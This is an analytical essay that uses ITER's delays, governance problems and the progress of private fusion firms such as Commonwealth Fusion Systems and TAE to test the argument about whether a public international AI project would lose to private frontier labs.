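# ITER, private fusion companies and the case for or against a public international AI project

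## ITER, the private fusion companies and the argument about AI

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Seven members share the work and the cost: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The project is years behind schedule. Several dozen private companies have raised money to build their own fusion machines, and most of them expect the private sector to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s.

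The contrast matters for AI policy because several proposals for a public international AI project take ITER as a model. Such a project would be an AI research or development body that several governments fund and oversee. Some people argue that if private firms have overtaken ITER, a public AI project would lose to the frontier labs, which are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Others draw the opposite lesson from ITER, and some doubt that fusion is a good guide to AI.

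### Fusion, the tokamak and Q

Fusion, which powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction to achieve on Earth joins two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to make helium and a neutron. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at high speed, which in practice means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it must not touch the walls of its container. Charged particles follow magnetic fields, so a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak uses magnets to hold the plasma in place.

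The performance of such a machine depends on the plasma's density, its temperature, and how long it keeps its heat. The product of these three, called the "triple product", determines the fusion gain, or Q, which is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that goes into the fuel. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on the book *The Future of Fusion Energy*, gives the usual milestones. At Q = 1, or "scientific breakeven", fusion releases as much energy as the fuel received. At Q = 5 the plasma is "burning". An infinite Q is ignition, when fusion sustains itself with no outside heating.

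The figure of 5 comes from how the energy of deuterium-tritium fusion is divided. The neutron carries about four fifths of it out of the plasma. The helium nucleus carries the remaining fifth and stays in the plasma, heating it. Self-heating therefore equals Q/5 times the outside heating, and the two are equal at Q = 5. Self-heating is Q/(Q + 5) of the total heating, or two thirds when Q is 10.

None of this measures electricity. Suppose a plant produced 500 megawatts of fusion heat at a Q of 10, and both its conversion of heat to electricity and its heating systems were 40 per cent efficient. It would generate 200 megawatts of electricity and use 125 of them to heat the plasma, and its pumps and refrigerators would need power too. AI Impacts' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* puts the usual requirement for a power plant at a Q above 5, to make up for such losses.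 A company that announces a Q above 1 has passed a scientific milestone but may still be a long way from a product.

### What ITER is for

ITER's main goal is to produce a burning plasma at a Q of 10, meaning 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for several minutes at a time. It will generate no electricity, since the site has no turbines and the cooling system will discard the heat. ITER is also meant to test technologies that a later power plant would need, but somebody else would have to build that plant even if ITER succeeded completely.

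International cooperation in fusion is older than ITER. In 1969, after surprisingly good results on the T-3 tokamak in Moscow, Soviet scientists invited a British team to measure the plasma temperature for themselves. Heninger, a former fusion researcher who moved into AI policy, recounts in the essay *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025) that researchers kept working together across the Iron Curtain. At the Geneva summit of 1985, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed a joint fusion project to President Ronald Reagan. Design work began in 1988. The United States withdrew in 1998 and returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined. India followed in 2005, and in November 2006 the seven members signed the agreement that set up the ITER Organization. They contribute mostly manufactured parts instead of cash.

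### Two private companies

A group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in 2018. Its first machine, SPARC, is a tokamak like ITER. SPARC is far smaller because its high-temperature superconducting (HTS) magnets, wound from a newer kind of tape, produce stronger fields. CFS wants SPARC to produce more energy from fusion than it takes to heat the fuel. It then plans to build ARC, a power plant whose electricity it would sell to the grid. Heninger thinks CFS is closer to building a fusion power plant than any other organisation.

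TAE Technologies, in California, was founded in 1998, eight years before the ITER agreement, so private competition in fusion is not entirely new. TAE uses a design called the field-reversed configuration. The plasma forms a thick ring inside a straight cylinder, and the current flowing round the ring produces much of the magnetic field that confines it. Unlike a tokamak, the machine needs no magnet coils through the middle of the ring. TAE's long-term aim has been to fuse hydrogen with boron, a reaction that releases few neutrons but needs a much hotter plasma than deuterium and tritium do.

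The companies build different machines, so their success would show different things about ITER. CFS and ITER both build tokamaks, so comparing them holds the basic design constant, though not the magnets. If TAE built a power plant first, the reason might be that the tokamak was the wrong choice, in which case a private tokamak company would have lost too.

These two are part of a larger industry. ITER's *Increased awareness in a changing landscape*, citing the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, counts nearly sixty private fusion ventures, more than twice as many as about five years before, with over $6 billion of investment in total. Investment has continued since then. Banks reported in July 2026, in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, that about 70 per cent of fusion firms still expected private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. The firms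 have a reason to give optimistic forecasts, because they need to convince investors.

### What a public AI project might be

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The label covers bodies that would do very different things. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who set out a version of the idea, was unsure whether to keep using the term. He wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that different design choices may lead to very different outcomes.

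Four kinds of project come up repeatedly:

- A rival to the frontier labs would train its own frontier models and compete with theirs. CFG's *EU needs a CERN moment*, from a European think tank, puts the cost of a world-class developer at €30–35 billion over three years.
- An exclusive project would have no lawful private rival among its members, because they would ban frontier AI training outside it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which cites ITER among its references.
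- A safety research centre would study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, working largely on models that companies had already built.
- A shared computing facility would give researchers access to chips they could not afford and let them pursue their own projects.

ITER was cited early in the debate about international AI projects, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023) by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper described four possible international bodies. One was an AI Safety Project, "modeled after large-scale scientific collaborations like ITER and CERN", which would have its own computing power and engineers and would get access to models by agreement with the leading developers. It would not try to build the best model itself, and it need not be intergovernmental, although ITER and CERN are. Another body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop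 or buy advanced AI and distribute it. The paper compared this one instead to the vaccine alliance Gavi, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank and a postwar plan for an Atomic Development Authority. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise mentions ITER only in connection with safety research.

In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, named CERN, the International Space Station and ITER as the inspiration for a joint AI "megaproject". The project might supply computing to any large research effort, train frontier models, work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or specialise in safety. Sastry, Heim and colleagues admired how countries, including geopolitical rivals, had pooled money in the three earlier projects for equipment too expensive for universities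 and even for some states. They saw a large cluster of AI chips as the same kind of purchase. They also thought that a project answerable to many countries would have more legitimacy than a company making decisions for everyone.

Speed is not one of those attractions. An advocate could accept that ITER has been slow and still want to copy its way of sharing costs, so ITER's slowness counts against the proposals only where delay would defeat their purpose.

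### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have set out the full case against a public AI project from the fusion record at any length. Different people have made its parts separately, often for other purposes, and the version that follows is a reconstruction:

1. Private companies have overtaken ITER.
2. They did so because ITER is public and international.
3. AI resembles fusion in the respects that matter.
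4. The public AI project would have to compete with private labs.

Therefore the public AI project would lose.

The closest to a complete statement of the argument appeared in online discussion of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). That research note asks what would happen if Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, took place in one project instead of several. One participant replied that fusion had many projects in the 1960s, then centralised and almost stopped progressing, and that AI would probably slow down in the same way. This covers much of premises 2 and 3. But the discussion was about merging Western projects, which would leave no rival Western lab to lose to, and anyone who wants more time to make AI safe could use the same fusion history to argue for a merger.

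The next three sections test the premises. Each has some support already, and each has an obvious place where it might give way.

The most common of the four claims is that private companies have overtaken ITER. The Fusion Report's *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?* questions the project's relevance in its title, and Heninger calls ITER "less of a flagship" than it used to be. ChinaTalk's *Fusion's DeepSeek Moment?* puts the estimated cost of SPARC at around a fiftieth of ITER's. But a lower cost is not an experimental result, and "overtaken" could mean a higher Q, an earlier first plasma, or just a more believable plan.

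The argument against a public AI project depends mostly on the claim that ITER struggled because it was public. *Space Sector vs. Fusion Sector* comes close to making this claim when it remarks that in ITER's era fusion innovation "stagnated somewhat in the absence of competition and geopolitical urgency". The same passage also attributes the private boom to better superconductors, power electronics and AI, and to growing demand for non-fossil power. If new magnets made small tokamaks possible, a company that started when ITER did might have been slow too, and ITER's trouble would be weak evidence about the effects of public ownership.

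Heninger gives the fullest list of similarities between AI and fusion. Both are emerging technologies with large possible effects on the world economy. Each has around ten major players, a mixture of companies and governments, and in each it took about $1 billion to build anything impressive. He also judged the leading companies to be about the same size, after adjusting for their ages. CFG's estimate for a single AI developer is more than thirty times that billion, which suggests that this part of the comparison quickly became outdated. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* also includes a guess that AI had more private investment and fusion more public investment. That difference weakens the analogy but supports the conclusion, since a public AI project would face much richer competitors than ITER does.

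Heninger argued that fusion companies with similar incentives mostly cooperate while AI companies race, so racing is a choice the AI industry has made. Readers of the essay disputed the comparison. One pointed out that AI can help to build better AI, whereas a fusion plant gives its owner no special advantage in designing the next one. Another, Ivan Vendrov, favoured pooling the world's development of foundation models in an international body modelled on ITER or CERN, because that would make the race less intense. He imagined this happening if private investors lost interest in funding the largest training runs. The public project could then take over the field without having to outcompete private companies.

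Whether a public project would have to compete with private labs depends on the kind of project. Brundage lists as an open design question how far a project would consolidate AI development and how far it would sit alongside existing efforts. A European developer like the one CFG describes would compete with private labs. MAGIC would have no rivals in its member countries as long as they enforced the ban, but a lab in a country outside the agreement could still get ahead of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an intermediate option, a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that could carry out the frontier training runs. Under this proposal, states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

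A safety centre would depend on the labs more than it competed with them, so it could fail even if no lab beat it to a better model. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a version that would negotiate access to the companies' best systems so that outside researchers could test and compare them. Ho and colleagues worried that companies might refuse to grant enough access, and that such a centre might draw safety researchers away from the labs that build frontier models.

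## Whether private companies have overtaken ITER

In July 2024, shortly after ITER announced its latest delay, Ryan Ramsey of the British company First Light Fusion said in TNW's *ITER troubles expose need for fusion between startups and governments* (2024) that private firms were "developing viable fusion schemes at a rate of progress that is much faster". He thought ITER would probably come too late to affect the energy transition by 2050, and called the project "simply not relevant to what we are doing".

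Ramsey was First Light's chief operating officer and had a rival technology to promote. That technology has little in common with ITER's, since First Light fires a projectile at a fuel target and doesn't use magnets to confine the fuel. Companies with magnetic machines were less critical of ITER. Peter Roos, who runs the Swedish firm Novatron, also expected a private company to build the first commercial plant. But he said that ITER's research helped firms like his, and he wanted more of it to go into technologies they could all use. Tokamak Energy, whose approach is the closest of the three to ITER's, asked for more exchange of knowledge.

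The Fusion Report, a newsletter that mostly covers commercial fusion, makes a fuller case. It puts the cost of ARC, CFS's planned power plant, at $2.5–4 billion, at most a fifth of ITER's. CFS expects to finish ARC in the early 2030s, while ITER will not reach its final stage until 2039. The newsletter expects that by then commercial machines will have tested much of what ITER is meant to test, such as tritium fuel handling and neutron damage to materials. It argues that ITER will look like California's high-speed rail line, a byword for wasted money, if the companies deliver on time, but will serve as insurance if they are late or fail.

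The newsletter wrongly compares ARC's planned 400 megawatts of electricity with 50 megawatts for ITER. The 50 megawatts are ITER's heating input, and its planned output is 500 megawatts of heat. If ARC turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, it would need 1,000 megawatts of heat to generate 400 megawatts of electricity, which would make it about twice as powerful as ITER rather than eight times. The rest of the case depends on whether CFS keeps to its dates and budget.

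### ITER's dates and costs

ITER was originally expected to cost €5.9 billion and start operating in 2016, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026). By 2016 the construction estimate had reached about €20 billion and the machine was far from finished. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as the original date for first plasma, when the machine first holds plasma. Construction began in 2010, and in 2016 ITER's governing council moved first plasma to 2025.

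Under ITER's current plan, from June 2024, research operation should begin in 2034 and fusion of deuterium alone in 2035. That reaction yields little energy, but it lets the operators test the machine before they use radioactive tritium. Operation with deuterium-tritium fuel, which ITER needs to reach a Q of 10, should follow in 2039.

ITER's 2024 plan delayed deuterium-tritium operation, the stage with the most important experiments, by four years, from 2035 in the 2016 plan to 2039. The start date moved further, from 2025 to 2034, but those two dates are for different milestones. The 2025 date was for a brief test in an incomplete machine, which one ITER executive has called largely symbolic, according to The Fusion Report. The new plan drops that test and starts with a more complete machine.

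Costs are harder to estimate. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, warned that the estimate for Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. Feore reports that the warning raised doubts about whether the EU could pay. Europe bears almost half the cost of construction, so scaling up its share would put the whole project above €50 billion. The Fusion Report gives a projected cost of $20–24 billion and mentions estimates as high as $65 billion. Estimates vary widely partly because members contribute parts, which cost more to make in some countries than in others.

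Assembly has gone better since the new plan. The core of the machine consists of nine wedge-shaped modules, each with a section of the steel vacuum vessel and two large magnet coils. The sixth weighs about 1,100 tonnes. More than 100 people took 30 hours to lower it into place in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule. Installing the seventh took 24 hours on 25–26 November, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026), and ITER plans to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027. All the large components for the core are now on site. Once all nine modules are in place, workers must join the vessel sections into a single sealed ring. Assembly is ahead of a schedule that ITER drew up only after missing earlier ones, but the pace suggests that the new dates are more realistic.

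### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

CFS's main achievement so far is its magnets. A large prototype coil worked in 2021, which led to a $1.8 billion funding round, and in 2024 a second prototype proved the pulsed magnets that SPARC also needs. SPARC's main field comes from 18 D-shaped coils. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written by the company's head of content, reports that CFS had tested 13 of them by August 2026 and found that they performed almost identically. Brandon Sorbom, the company's chief science officer, recalls that outside physicists who looked at the early plans doubted only whether anyone could build the magnets. If he is right, CFS has already dealt with the largest technical risk those physicists saw, though it has yet to make a plasma in SPARC.

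SPARC has fallen behind schedule. In 2021 CFS expected the machine to run in 2025. When CFS raised another $863 million in 2025, SPARC was about 65 per cent complete, and the construction magazine ENR reported that it might produce net fusion energy as early as 2027. In January 2026, with the first of the 18 magnets just installed, Fortune (2026) reported that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of the year and make its first plasma in 2027. By July, according to Fusion Energy Base, the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, estimated that the machine was roughly 80 per cent built and expected construction to end in early to mid-2027.

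SPARC went from 65 to 80 per cent complete in about a year. At that pace, the last fifth would take more than another year, extending construction past the middle of 2027. These percentages are rough, and the remaining work may go faster, but a first plasma in 2028 would not be very surprising.

First plasma will be a low-power test, and CFS then plans to raise the power in stages. Shankland describes two routes to a Q above 1. The operators could run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in a relatively undemanding state called L-mode. Or they could use a weaker field and put the plasma into H-mode, in which its edge stays hotter and its pressure rises. CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10 and a fusion power of 50–100 megawatts, so the machine could fall well short of its design and still reach a Q above 1.

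The date for ARC has moved less. When CFS launched in 2018, its founders talked of putting fusion power on the grid within 15 years, and the company still promises electricity from its Virginia site in the early 2030s. SPARC's two-year delay therefore leaves CFS less time to learn from it before building ARC.

### TAE Technologies

TAE has worked for much longer and achieved less. It has built five machines and raised more than $1.3 billion since 1998 (Fortune, 2025). The latest machine, Norm, forms its plasma using only beams of neutral atoms, which makes the design simpler and cheaper. An upgraded Norm still has to reach 100 million degrees Celsius, which TAE Technologies calls "readily achievable" and says other facilities have done. Tokamaks have reached that temperature, but TAE's machine is not a tokamak, and its hydrogen-boron fuel needs a far higher one.

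TAE Technologies plans to go straight to building a 50-megawatt power plant called Da Vinci. It told investors that construction would start in 2026, with first plasma in 2029, net energy in 2030 and power in 2031. In early 2019 its chief executive, Michl Binderbauer, predicted commercial fusion in about five years, which would have been around 2024.

A private fusion company may run out of money before it overtakes ITER. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Media's Fusion Partner Faced Claims Over Unpaid Bills* (2025) reported that at least nine suppliers and vendors sued TAE Technologies over unpaid bills in the 16 months to December 2025. That month TAE Technologies (2025) announced a merger with Trump Media & Technology Group, a social media company whose majority owner is President Donald Trump, in a share deal worth more than $6 billion. Trump Media agreed to provide up to $200 million in cash at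 signing and another $100 million when it filed the share registration, according to World Nuclear News' *Trump Media announces merger with fusion firm TAE Technologies*.

In October 2026, Sara Fischer of the news site Axios raised the doubts again in an interview with Kevin McGurn, Trump Media's interim chief executive. She said that TAE had itself raised doubt about its ability to keep going, and asked whether the merger was in effect a bailout. In Trump Media's *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript* (2026), McGurn replied that his company had built up its bitcoin and cash to buy a "crown jewel asset", but he did not dispute the doubt. He also said that TAE was still choosing among about six states for Da Vinci, which left little of 2026 to start building.

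Trump Media and TAE first expected to merge in mid-2026 and now expect to do so by the end of the year. Trump Media's shareholders are due to vote on 14 December. In its November announcement, Trump Media (2026) warned that TAE might never develop or commercialise a viable reactor. Companies routinely include such warnings in filings, so the suppliers' lawsuits are better evidence of trouble. ITER has been late for most of its history without facing this danger, because a treaty commits its members to keep contributing.

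The table gives the main dates for all three, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Milestone | Promised | Revised | Achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITER: start of operation | 2016 | 2018, then 2025, now 2034 | No; seven of nine modules in place |
| ITER: deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 (2016 plan) | 2039 | No |
| CFS: SPARC running | 2025 (said in 2021) | 2027 | No; about 80 per cent built in July 2026 |
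| CFS: power from ARC | By 2033 (said in 2018) | Early 2030s | No |
| TAE: commercial fusion | About 2024 (said in 2019) | First power in 2031 | No |
| TAE: start of work on Da Vinci | 2026 | None announced | No state chosen by 20 October 2026 |
| TAE: merger completed | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 | No; vote due on 14 December |

### Money and construction

CFS has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30 per cent of all the capital the fusion industry has ever raised (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). That implies a total of about $13 billion. In December 2026, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, gave a similar figure of €11.5 billion for venture capital. Private fusion companies together have therefore raised less than even the low estimates of ITER's cost.

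Private companies are catching up with ITER in funding. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025, according to PitchBook figures in TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The industry survey that Banks reported in July 2026 recorded an increase of $4.5 billion. If ITER cost €55 billion between 2006 and 2039, it would average less than €2 billion a year, so private fusion probably now takes in more each year than ITER spends. This shows what investors expect, but it is an odd measure of success because critics mainly complain that ITER costs too much.

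CFS is ahead of ITER on construction. It should have SPARC running about nine years after the company began, whereas ITER will take 28 years from the signing of its agreement. SPARC is a much smaller machine, which explains part of the difference, but its schedule has also slipped less. In 2021 CFS allowed four years for SPARC and now looks likely to need six or seven, while ITER's members allowed ten years and will need nearly three times as many.

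TAE has no such lead. Even if it meets every date in its current plan, it will first produce power 33 years after its founding, so private ownership has not been enough to make fusion quick.

### Physics and electricity

The only machine to have reached a Q above 1 is the US government's National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. NIF compresses small fuel pellets with 192 lasers. In 2022 it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5, and it has since reached 8.6 megajoules in one shot. The lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity for the 2022 shot, more than a hundred times what the fusion produced, so NIF is far from being a power plant. CFS accepts that no other machine has passed a Q of 1, as Shankland wrote in August 2026.

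China's EAST, a public tokamak, also set a notable endurance record by holding a high-confinement plasma for 1,066 seconds, though without net gain. Private companies have therefore not overtaken the public sector in physics results. But NIF and EAST are national projects, so their results are not evidence of success for ITER, which has not yet made a plasma.

SPARC will probably change this. If CFS reaches a Q above 1 in 2027, it will be twelve years before ITER starts using deuterium-tritium fuel, so SPARC could run a decade late and still get there first. ITER would keep one distinct goal, to hold its full power for at least 400 seconds. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most. He has an obvious interest in pointing this out, but the point is fair because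 a plant that sells electricity must run steadily.

Nobody has sold electricity from fusion. The earliest prominent promise is from Helion Energy, an American company, to supply Microsoft by 2028. Steven Cowley, who directs the US government's Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that by the late 2030s a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses. He thinks such plants will then need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Most of the firms in the July survey expect a commercial reactor at least a decade sooner. Cowley's caution seems better founded, since plants that burn tritium will have to breed at least some of it themselves, and researchers have done this only in the laboratory.

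ITER will use perhaps 300 megawatts of electricity and generate none, and the EU is already preparing for companies to build the power plants that follow it. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission set out a plan to have the rules and finance for the first commercial plants in place by 2034, five years before ITER is due to burn any tritium.

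## Why ITER was slow, and what the companies owe to public research

ITER's members contribute mostly manufactured parts rather than money because each wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. The European Union supplies 45.5 per cent of the project and the other six members just over 9 per cent each. Every member has a procurement office, called a domestic agency, that is legally independent of the ITER Organization in France. The ITER Organization agrees the specifications for each package of work, the agency picks a manufacturer, and the ITER Organization then has to assemble the parts it receives.

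Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's director-general in 2015, described the drawbacks of dividing the work that year in *Pull together for fusion*. Europe was to make seven of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel and South Korea the other two, though Korea took over two more in 2016. The two contractors used different methods and tolerances, and each had to build its own mock-ups to prove its process. Changing one component meant changing others, and the ITER Organization had to negotiate each change with the agencies and their suppliers. Bigot put the cost by then at tens of millions of euros. That is little for a project of ITER's size, so the lost time probably did more damage than the duplicated work.

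Some of the sharing was hard to avoid. Pietro Barabaschi, who has led ITER since 2022, reports in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025) that six of the seven members helped make the magnets, which took about 17 years. The strongest magnets needed almost 700 tonnes of niobium-tin wire, and world production had been about 15 tonnes a year.

### Weak central authority

The ITER agreement requires an outside review of the project's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the 2013 review. His team warned that ITER was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They found the leadership weak and thought the central staff did not see their success as dependent on the domestic agencies' success. An Indian team had raised many of the same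 problems in 2011.

The members built some of this weakness into the organisation. Each had a deputy director-general who ran a large department at ITER and also officially represented that member. Japan received the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor, and it kept that right for the second, Osamu Motojima. Motojima said he could not always appoint the best-qualified people to important posts. Robert Iotti, who chaired ITER's governing council, replied that Motojima had the power to do so but did not always resist political pressure.

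Design changes also caused disputes. If advances in physics meant that a component needed altering, the agency responsible could ask all the members to cover the extra cost, and some might not think the change necessary. Iotti told Physics Today that such arguments could last for months (*New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, 2015). The director-general had almost no money of his own to settle them, whereas the chief executive of a private company could simply have decided whether to make the change.

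Bigot took the job on condition that he had authority over the whole project. The council let him make technical decisions, set up a board where he met the agency heads every month, and agreed to a reserve fund of "several percent" of the components' cost. Bigot thought an industrial project needed about 20 per cent.

### Faulty parts and hidden delays

The reforms did not prevent the worst manufacturing problems. In 2020, engineers found that the edges of the four Korean vessel sectors were too uneven to weld together. In April 2022, they found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which sit between the vessel and the magnets. ITER had to take out the one vessel sector it had already installed. The French nuclear regulator had stopped assembly a few months before the cracks were found, partly because it doubted that the radiation shielding was adequate.

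Europe and Korea both had trouble with the uneven edges, so the problem can't simply be blamed on the split between them. Barabaschi reports that by mid-2025 ITER had repaired the edges of four sectors and was working on two more, and Korea made only four. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023) attributes the cracked pipes to poor surface preparation before welding. A project run by one country, or by a company, could have had both problems. ITER's spokesman also blamed the pandemic and the difficulty of making large components for the first time.

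ITER was slow to admit how late it was. The journalist Charles Seife sued the US government for documents about the project and described them in Scientific American's *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. ITER internally estimated the delay at about 17 months in November 2021 and about 35 months by June 2022. In early July 2022, its website still listed December 2025 as the machine's start date. The project's leaders had warned in 2020 that they would miss that date, but they hid the length of the delay. This secrecy gave legislators less reason to demand changes, though it did not make the parts late. Private companies can be just as secretive, and outsiders cannot use freedom-of-information law to get their schedules.

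Barabaschi accepts much of the case against ITER. He writes that organisational complexity and political constraints "contributed substantially" to the overruns, and he said in ITER's *Pietro Barabaschi has a message* (2026) that "too much deference to collaboration slowed execution". But he doesn't think such problems are inevitable. Assembling and installing one of the nine modules took 18 months in 2021 and six and a half to seven and a half months in 2025. Practice explains some of the improvement, but the same seven members owned the project throughout, so international ownership alone cannot explain the slow pace in 2021.

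### What stronger magnets changed

The main rival explanation is that ITER's designers had to work with weaker magnets. At a given temperature, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the square of the plasma's pressure. The magnetic field that holds the plasma in place exerts a pressure of its own, which is proportional to the square of the field strength, B. A tokamak can only hold plasma whose pressure is a small fraction of the magnetic pressure. Physicists call this fraction beta. If beta stays the same, then:

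plasma pressure ∝ B², so fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (B²)² = B⁴

Other things being equal, fusion power density rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field multiplies it by 16. *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely, Greenwald and colleagues, 2020) gives the field at the centre of the plasma as 5.3 tesla for ITER and 12.2 tesla for SPARC. *Feasibility of Negative Triangularity Equilibria in the SPARC Tokamak* (2026) uses the same figure for SPARC. SPARC's field is therefore 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, and 2.3 to the fourth power is about 28.

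The difference between the actual designs is smaller. Creely and colleagues projected 140 megawatts of fusion power for SPARC, or about 7 megawatts per cubic metre. ITER's 500 megawatts would come from about 830 cubic metres of plasma, or 0.6 megawatts per cubic metre, so SPARC's power density would be about 12 times as high. If SPARC produces only the 50–100 megawatts CFS now talks of, the ratio would be four to eight. One reason the difference is smaller is that SPARC will run at a low beta, which makes the plasma less likely to become unstable.

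A high power density does not guarantee a high Q, because a small plasma loses its heat quickly. In the standard formula that Creely and colleagues use, the time a plasma keeps its heat rises with almost the square of the machine's radius. A stronger magnetic field has only a weak direct effect on that time, but it lets the plasma carry more current, which lengthens the time considerably. Creely and colleagues project a Q of about 11 for SPARC, close to ITER's target, in about 2 per cent of ITER's volume.

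ITER's designers could not have used a magnetic field as strong as SPARC's. The best superconductor available to them, niobium-tin, worked up to about 13 tesla at the coil, which allowed only 5 or 6 tesla in the plasma. At 5.3 tesla, a tokamak needs a radius of about 6 metres to reach a Q of 10, whereas SPARC's radius is 1.85 metres. Creely and colleagues conclude that ITER was roughly the smallest machine that could do its job. Many of these researchers worked for CFS or MIT and had a reason to stress the importance of magnets, but here they are defending ITER's designers. Heninger adds that the new superconducting tape made a first reactor cheap enough for venture capital to fund. A private company that started in 2006 would have needed a machine as large as ITER, and it is hard to see who would have paid for it.

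If governments had only wanted to show net energy from a plasma, they could probably have done it sooner and more cheaply. Physicists had proposed several small tokamaks with strong copper magnets, such as America's BPX and Italy's Ignitor, and Creely and colleagues think these would probably have reached a Q of 1. Copper magnets use too much electricity for a power plant, and nobody completed any of the machines.

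It is less certain that strong magnets will make power plants small. The force on the coils rises with the square of the field, so they need stronger supports, which take up space in the middle of the machine. Auclair, Boudes and colleagues modelled plants with 2,000 megawatts of fusion power in *Impact of mechanical constraints on tokamak design* (2026). With ordinary steel and the usual arrangement of coils, they found no workable design above 20 tesla at the coil. Plants with a radius below 4 metres looked feasible only with a stronger steel combined with other new and riskier choices. Barabaschi points out that a smaller machine also has less wall area to absorb the heat. A small power plant still needs a layer more than a metre thick to breed tritium and shield the magnets. SPARC has no such layer because it is an experiment.

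ITER had to be large because of its magnets, but its size does not explain why it missed its own deadlines. The members already knew how large it would be when they promised that it would start operating in 2016, two years before CFS existed. They expected it to begin using deuterium-tritium fuel about five years after it started. If ITER had kept to this plan, it would have been doing its main experiments in the early 2020s, and no private company would have had a chance of doing such experiments first.

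Some of the delay came from making promises before the design was ready. Franklin Orr, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, admitted in 2015 that the early design was not advanced enough to produce realistic cost estimates. Private companies also make this mistake, as TAE's forecasts show.

### Other public machines

The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, was both public and international. European governments argued for about two years over where to put it and chose the site in 1977. Construction then went roughly to plan, and JET made its first plasma in June 1983. Creely and colleagues count nine years from the start of JET's design to its operation. They planned seven years for SPARC, a smaller machine, but it will also have taken about nine if it starts operating in 2027. The US government's TFTR tokamak took seven years, so having several owners may have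 delayed JET by about two years, roughly the length of the argument over its site.

JET's members mostly paid in cash, and a central team placed the contracts. Its magnets were copper, which made them easier to build than ITER's. Bigot thought CERN also had an advantage over ITER, because its members were all European and used the same standards. JET suggests that an internationally owned project doesn't have to be slow. It is also some evidence that ITER was harmed less by public funding than by having members who supplied parts instead of cash and worked in very different ways.

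Wendelstein 7-X, a German stellarator that confines plasma with twisted magnets, had one host country and was still very late. It was due to start in the mid-2000s but made its first plasma in December 2015. Much of the delay came from problems with its superconducting coils, which were extremely hard to manufacture. Giving ITER to one country would not have removed this kind of risk.

China's BEST is a state-backed, compact, high-field tokamak with the same target as SPARC, a Q above 1 in 2027. Neither machine has reached it yet. Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of CFS, called BEST a "less sophisticated competitor" to SPARC in his testimony to the US Congress (*Written Testimony of Dr. Bob Mumgaard*, 2025). He was asking for public money, which gave him a reason to make China look threatening. If BEST finishes on schedule, it will be good evidence that a government can move as fast as a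 private company when it builds a small machine on its own.

A comparison of four or five machines of different sizes and designs cannot establish why ITER was slow, but it makes it hard to believe that the only reason was that ITER was public. The way its members divided the work and the authority seems to have added years to the time any owner would have needed to build a machine of that size.

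### How public research helped the companies

SPARC's closest predecessor is Alcator C-Mod, a small high-field tokamak at MIT that the US Department of Energy funded for more than two decades. Mumgaard and Brandon Sorbom, two of CFS's founders, worked on it. On its last day, 30 September 2016, C-Mod set a record for plasma pressure that still stands, according to the company's own history, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (2026). Phil Snyder, who helped run those final experiments and now works for CFS, explains that doubling the pressure lets a machine produce the same power from a quarter of the volume.

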